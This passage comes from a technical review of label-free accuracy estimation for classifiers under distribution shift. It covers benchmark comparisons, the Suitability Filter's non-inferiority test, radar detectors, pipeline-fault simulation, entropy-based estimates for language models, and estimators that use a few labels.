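| Average entropy | 4.0 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| ATC | 3.7 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.8 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 6.8 |
| Fréchet distance | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Bag of prototypes | 3.6 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
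| Nuclear norm | 3.6 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Agreement-on-the-line, adapted | 3.3 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 4.5 |

On the corrupted sets, every method except the Fréchet distance had an error between 3.3 and 4.0 points, so a test on corruptions alone would have shown little difference between them. On the 180 new datasets, the errors ranged from 4.5 to 7.4. The adapted agreement method performed best, but it needs other networks besides the classifier. The nuclear norm was the best of the methods that need only the classifier's outputs, and it had the lowest error on generated images.

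The averages again hide large differences between classifiers and between test sets. For the classifier ShuffleNetV2, ATC had a lower error over the 180 datasets than the nuclear norm, 5.1 points against 5.9. The nuclear norm was off by 3.0 points on the ordinary Google searches but by 10.9 on those from Bing. Uneven class sizes may be part of the reason, since Sun and colleagues found that removing one or two classes from the test sets also made the nuclear norm less reliable.

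The estimates had larger errors on datasets that looked less like the training images, and the largest were on cartoons. Training the classifier on photographs from Flickr instead of CIFAR-10 reduced the errors, presumably because those photographs are more like the web images. The errors also rose for every method as the test sets shrank to as few as 100 images, and more so on the new datasets than on the corrupted ones. Part of that increase must come from the measured accuracy, which itself has a sampling error of 4 points with 100 images at an accuracy of 80%.

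The errors measured in this leave-one-out test are hard to generalize to a new hospital, because the test set can closely resemble the calibration data. When the red images from Flickr are the test set, for example, the images in Flickr's 14 other colours stay in the calibration data. Leaving out a whole website, or all the cartoons, would come closer to the case of a hospital that resembles none of the others.

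The main comparison also lacks a baseline that guesses the same accuracy for every dataset. In separate experiments on making networks more robust, accuracies on the 180 datasets ranged from about 40% to 99%, and most lay between 60% and 90%. If the accuracies in this test were spread evenly between 60% and 90%, always guessing 75% would give an MAE of 7.5 points, not much worse than the confidence methods. If they were spread evenly over the whole range, always guessing the midpoint would give an MAE of about 15 points, and the confidence methods would look much better by comparison.

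Later collections are larger but serve other purposes. *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress* introduces Lifelong-CIFAR10 and Lifelong-ImageNet, with 1.69 and 1.98 million test images, to reduce overfitting to benchmarks that researchers reuse. Because evaluating many models on them takes a lot of computation, it also introduces Sort & Search, a more efficient evaluation framework.

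The data in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* are better suited to testing label-free accuracy estimates. They contain 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each recaptured under 54 conditions from a screen and 162 from a print. Although these changes are physical, every recaptured image keeps its original label, so the test would need no new annotation. But all 216 conditions use the same 1,000 photographs, so averaging over them would remove little of the sampling error, which is 1.6 points at 50% accuracy.

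## Deciding whether a model is good enough on a new dataset

A hospital can use an accuracy estimate to decide whether to use a tumour classifier, reject it, or collect labels first, but the decision also depends on the lowest accuracy the hospital can accept. If it needs 80%, an estimate of 65% leads to the right choice even if the true accuracy is 50%, an error of 15 points, but an estimate of 82% leads to the wrong choice if the true accuracy is 79%, an error of only 3 points. A low MAE therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions, because errors matter most near the required accuracy.

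### Testing for a drop beyond a margin

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turns accuracy estimation into a decision about whether a classifier is good enough on a user's unlabeled data. A classifier is suitable if its accuracy on that data is at most a chosen margin, $m$, below its accuracy on labeled test data from the source. The filter returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive".

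1. Compute twelve signals for each input from the classifier's logits and probabilities. They include confidence, entropy, energy, the largest logit and the gap between the two largest logits.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these signals whether the classifier is right, using labeled source data that served neither for training nor for testing. Its output for an input $x$ is a probability of correctness, $p_c(x)$.
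3. Average $p_c$ over the test data and over the user's data. The averages, $\mu_{\text{test}}$ and $\mu_u$, are two accuracy estimates.
4. Test whether $\mu_u$ is more than $m$ below $\mu_{\text{test}}$.

The last step is a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that accuracy has dropped by more than the margin and asks whether the data contradict this. With $s$ for the standard deviation of $p_c$ and $n$ for the number of inputs in each dataset, the test statistic is

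$$t = \frac{\mu_u + m - \mu_{\text{test}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{test}}^2/n_{\text{test}} + s_u^2/n_u}} .$$

For large samples and a 5% significance level, the filter returns "suitable" if $t$ is above 1.64.

Suppose the margin is five points. The estimated accuracy is 90% on 2,000 test patches, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and 87% on 1,000 patches from a new hospital, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Then $t = 0.02/0.0091 = 2.2$, and the classifier is suitable. With the same estimate and standard deviation on only 100 patches from the hospital, $t$ would be 0.8 and the result inconclusive. An estimate of 86% on 1,000 patches would also be inconclusive, with a $t$ of 1.1. An inconclusive result can therefore mean either that accuracy has dropped too far or that the hospital sent too few patches.

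If the average $p_c$ equals true accuracy on both datasets, the filter approves an unsuitable classifier at most 5% of the time. The guarantee also requires independent samples and roughly normal averages. When the averages are off, Pouget and colleagues correct the margin. Let $\Delta$ be the average $p_c$ minus the true accuracy on a dataset. The corrected margin is

$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{test}} - \Delta_u .$$

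Suppose the estimate of 87% is 4 points too high, so that accuracy at the hospital is really 83%, a drop of 7 points. The corrected margin is then 1 point, $t$ becomes −2.2, and the filter no longer approves the classifier. An equal overestimate on both datasets cancels, as it does in difference of confidences. But finding $\Delta_u$ requires labels from the new hospital. Pouget and colleagues accept that without $\Delta_u$ the filter has no guaranteed error rate, as the impossibility result would lead one to expect.

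They tested the filter on three WILDS datasets with a margin of zero and no correction. The tasks were to classify land use in satellite images, genetic treatments in images of cells, and toxic online comments. The last column of the table gives the share of unsuitable cases that the filter approved.

| Data | User data | Correct decisions (%) | Wrong approvals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Source distribution | 81.8 | 2.7 |
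| Satellite images | Later years | 91.9 | 1.8 |
| Cell images | Source experiments | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Cell images | New experiments | 97.5 | 3.1 |
| Comments | Groups within the source data | 93.3 | 0.2 |

Wrong approvals stayed below 5% in every row. Accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points in 8,400 of the nearly 29,000 runs on satellite images, and the filter never approved the classifier in those 8,400. The runs used only three trained networks and 46 sets of user images, some of which overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 29,000 independent tests. Accuracy had fallen in nearly three quarters of the runs on later years, so the share of correct decisions should be compared with that of a filter that always returned "inconclusive", which would have been right about three quarters of the time. On the cell images, accuracy ranged from 2% to 50% between groups, which made most decisions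 easy.

Testing with a margin of zero also hides a weakness of the filter. On the satellite images, the filter overestimated accuracy more as true accuracy fell, but the overestimate grew more slowly than the drop, so estimated accuracy still fell. That is enough with a margin of zero, because the filter only has to detect some drop. But with a margin of five points, a filter that estimates a 7-point drop as 3 points would wrongly approve the model. In the one experiment that Pouget and colleagues ran with a five-point margin, miscalibration did raise the rate of wrong approvals.

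Combining twelve signals brought little benefit. On later satellite images, energy alone gave the same share of correct decisions as the combination (91.9%), with 0.8% wrong approvals. The choice of signal still matters, because the filter approved 81% of the unsuitable cases when it used only the standard deviation of the logits.

The filter addresses covariate shift but not label shift, and it assumes the user's sample is representative. Repeated use needs a further correction. If a hospital runs the test each month on a classifier whose accuracy is exactly at the margin, the chance of at least one approval in twelve independent tests is 46%.

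### Radar detectors in changing seas

*Suitability Filter* compares a classifier's estimated accuracy on new data with its estimated accuracy on source data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* instead uses the estimate to decide when to retrain a detector that searches for ships and buoys among radar echoes from the sea. Retraining too often is expensive and can add errors, and the operator rarely has labels in time for this decision.

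The radar study uses confidence optimal transport under a new name. This method uses the class frequencies from training, whereas average confidence implicitly accepts the frequencies that the detector predicts. Suppose half of the training echoes were targets, but in rough seas the detector calls 80% of echoes targets, always with 95% confidence. Average confidence gives an error of 5%. Confidence optimal transport moves 30% of the echoes to the other class to restore equal shares. Each moved echo counts as 0.95 errors and each of the others as 0.05, so the estimated error is $0.7\times0.05+0.3\times0.95=32\%$. If the class frequencies are unchanged, the true error is at least 30%.

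A second version counts the echoes whose cost exceeds a threshold, which the study sets on validation data as in ATC.

The data are 71 recordings of 65.5 seconds each, made at hourly intervals off the Chinese coast in November 2022. The study trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the other 70, for 560 estimates. Most recordings had low error rates, so the study grouped the tests by true error rate and averaged the MAE over the groups. The table gives this balanced error in points. In the five-class task, the detector also identifies which of four kinds of target is present.

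| Method | Target or no target | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Reweighting by confidence | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Training frequencies as reference | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Training frequencies, with threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The confidence methods' errors grew as the detectors got worse, so an operator relying on them would have been least likely to retrain the detectors that needed it most. Balancing gives the few severe failures a lot of weight, which suits this decision but probably makes the error larger than an ordinary MAE would be. The comparison omits earlier versions of confidence optimal transport, so it is evidence for the choice of reference but not for a new estimator.

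The method depends on class frequencies staying the same, the condition that failed on CelebA. The study did not test what happens when they change. It notes that the method can miss the errors of a detector that systematically swaps classes, because the overall proportions stay the same. All recordings come from one radar over less than three days, and one of the four kinds of target is simulated.

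### When the population and the data pipeline both change

Sometimes data changes only because the software that records it has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that use tables of customer data, such as one that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, or because a join, the step that matches users to their listening records, has failed and filled the gaps with zeros.

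A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. In the labeled data, 80% of users are active, and 5% of them cancel. The other 20% are inactive, and half of them cancel. A classifier that predicts cancellation for every inactive user is right 86% of the time. In a later week, the table shows 50% of users as inactive. If they really are, accuracy is $0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.5=72.5\%$. If only 20% are, and a failed join has set the recorded activity of the other 30% to zero, the classifier is wrong about nearly all of that 30%, and accuracy is 59%. The table is the same in both cases, but you could tell them apart from a log of failed joins.

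Leest and colleagues use such logs to recreate the new conditions on old data that have labels.

1. Find which steps of the data pipeline changed, and how often each change occurred.
2. Apply the same faults to the labeled data. If a join now fails for a quarter of users, erase the affected columns for a quarter of the labeled rows and fill them in as the pipeline does.
3. Reweight the labeled rows to match the new population, using only columns that the faults did not affect.
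4. Run the model on the altered rows and compute its weighted accuracy from their labels.

A demonstration on real subscription data compared two standard estimators of the F1 score. Importance weighting was off by 1 point under a simulated change in listening habits and by 16 points under a simulated failed join. The other estimator uses optimal transport to pair each new row with a labeled one and copies its label, assuming that only the recorded features changed. It was off by 41 points under the change in habits and by 5 points under the failed join. When both changes occurred together, importance weighting was off by 11 points and optimal transport by 36, while assuming no change in F1 gave an error of only 6.

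The main experiments used twelve public datasets with different populations, plus data on subscriptions, taxi trips and loans followed over time. Leest and colleagues added faults to the data: missing values, outdated activity records, and changes in how the pipeline calculates a feature. The table gives the MAE of the accuracy estimates in points. It omits taxi trips because that task predicts a duration, not a class.

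| Data and fault | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Pairing rows | Population step only | Fault step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve datasets, missing values | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Twelve datasets, changed calculation | 3.3 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Subscriptions, missing values | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Subscriptions, outdated records | 12.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
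| Subscriptions, changed calculation | 13.5 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Loans, missing values | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Loans, changed calculation | 8.6 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

Using both steps gave the lowest error in every row, though the gain over importance weighting was sometimes less than a point. But for the F1 score on loans with missing values, assuming no change gave a lower error (2.9 points) than using both steps (3.4 points).

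The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help by restoring one faulty step and leaving the others unchanged. In a twelve-week simulation with subscription data, a failed join affected many users in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little. In week 12, repairing outdated activity records would have lowered the F1 score.

These results assume that engineers have identified each fault correctly. When Leest and colleagues added four faults at once, the errors grew as they left more of the faults unidentified. They did not test misidentified faults. The reweighting also fails if the relation between the unaffected columns and the outcome changes. In week 8 of the simulation, performance fell sharply for a reason unrelated to the added faults, and the method missed the drop. The cancellation rate had nearly doubled in a week, and labels would have arrived only after 37 days.

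### One language model on several sets of questions

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so its answers do not form a prediction matrix. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) instead uses the probabilities that the model computes for each token (a word or word fragment) as it writes. For every token in an answer, the method computes the entropy of the 20 most probable options. It summarises these entropies with statistics such as the mean, maximum and spread, and a random forest is trained to predict from them whether the answer is correct. The estimated accuracy on an unlabeled set of questions is the average predicted probability that an answer is correct.

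They fitted a separate predictor for each of nine openly available models, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, on labeled questions from some of ten mathematics and science benchmarks, then used it to estimate that model's accuracy on the others. When they trained the predictors on one easy and one very hard benchmark, the MAE ranged from 3 to 15 points, depending on the model. With two benchmarks of medium difficulty, it ranged from 9 to 19. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with true accuracy in both cases, but the MAE was 3 points with the first pair of benchmarks and 9 with the second. As with the fitted lines for image classifiers, labeled datasets that span a wide range of accuracies evidently help.

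More labeled benchmarks also reduced the median error, from 20–27 points with one benchmark to 6–16 with four. Over all combinations of up to four training benchmarks, a version of ATC that used the maximum entropy had a median error of 8 points, compared with 13 for the random forest. But this version was the best of 17, and someone without labels from the new task would not know which to choose.

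Some developers use agreement between repeated answers as a signal of accuracy instead. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on four sets of financial questions with models from two leading families. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. An estimator that counts consistent answers as correct would miss these errors.

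Ranking datasets by estimated accuracy may be enough to decide where to spend a labeling budget. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, ranked 15 cities by how well a classifier recognised offensive tweets, and 15 product categories by how well it judged reviews. Language models that predicted the classifier's errors gave better rankings than measures of how much the text had changed. The rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed widely between domains, so they work best for finding domains where a classifier clearly fails.

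### Checking an estimate with a few labels

Labels from the new dataset provide information about accuracy that unlabeled inputs lack. If pathologists label 100 randomly chosen patches and the classifier gets 88% of them right, the standard error is 3.2 points, which is too large to show that accuracy is above 85%. With 730 labels and the same measured accuracy, the standard error is 1.2 points, and it is fairly clear that accuracy is above 85%.

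Labels can also correct an estimate instead of replacing it. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, describe the difference estimator, an established method from survey statistics. Let $\hat z_i$ be the predicted probability that the classifier is right on input $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if not. With $N$ unlabeled inputs and a random sample $S$ of $n$ that receive labels, the estimate is

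$$\hat a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(z_i-\hat z_i).$$

Suppose the average predicted accuracy is 87% over 5,000 patches. In a random labeled sample of 100, the average predicted accuracy is 88%, but the classifier is right on only 82. Subtracting the 6-point difference from 87% gives an estimate of 81%. Poor predictions make this estimate less precise, but they don't bias it, because the labeled sample is used to correct for their systematic error.

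The difference estimator needs fewer labels when a classifier makes its mistakes on inputs where it is visibly uncertain. Suppose two classifiers are both 80% accurate and their predicted probabilities are correct. If the first has a 98% chance of being right on half of its inputs and a 62% chance on the rest, the estimator needs 80% as many labels as simple counting for the same precision. If the second has a 99% chance on three quarters of its inputs and a 23% chance on the rest, the estimator needs only 32% as many.

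Another way to reduce labeling is to group the inputs by predicted correctness and label the same proportion of each group. For one image model, Fogliato and colleagues found that this cut the number of labels needed about tenfold on CIFAR-10 and fivefold on photographs of cars, but saved nothing on frames from a simulated environment. They also considered labeling more inputs from the groups where correctness varies most, which can save more labels but can be less precise than a simple random sample if the estimates of that variation are wrong.

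The corrected margin in *Suitability Filter* also depends on a labeled sample. In the example with a five-point margin, the filter overestimated accuracy by 4 points. If the signals predict correctness only weakly, an estimate of that error from 100 labels has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is most of the margin. The guarantee assumes the correction is exact, so a small sample can make an unsuitable classifier look suitable.

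When data arrive continuously, labeling can continue too. In tests on image classification and on a question-answering language model, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines one labeled input with 15 unlabeled ones at every time step.

Other classifiers for the same task can make estimates from a small labeled sample more accurate. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) present one such method in *Evaluating Multiple Models Using Labeled and Unlabeled Data*. It models how several classifiers' probabilities are distributed within each class, and uses this to infer likely labels for the unlabeled inputs. With 20 to 100 labels and 1,000 unlabeled inputs, the method reduced estimation error by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labels alone. It requires labeled and unlabeled data from the same distribution, so each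 hospital would need its own labels. At 20 to 100 labels per site, the five hospitals would need 100 to 500 in total.
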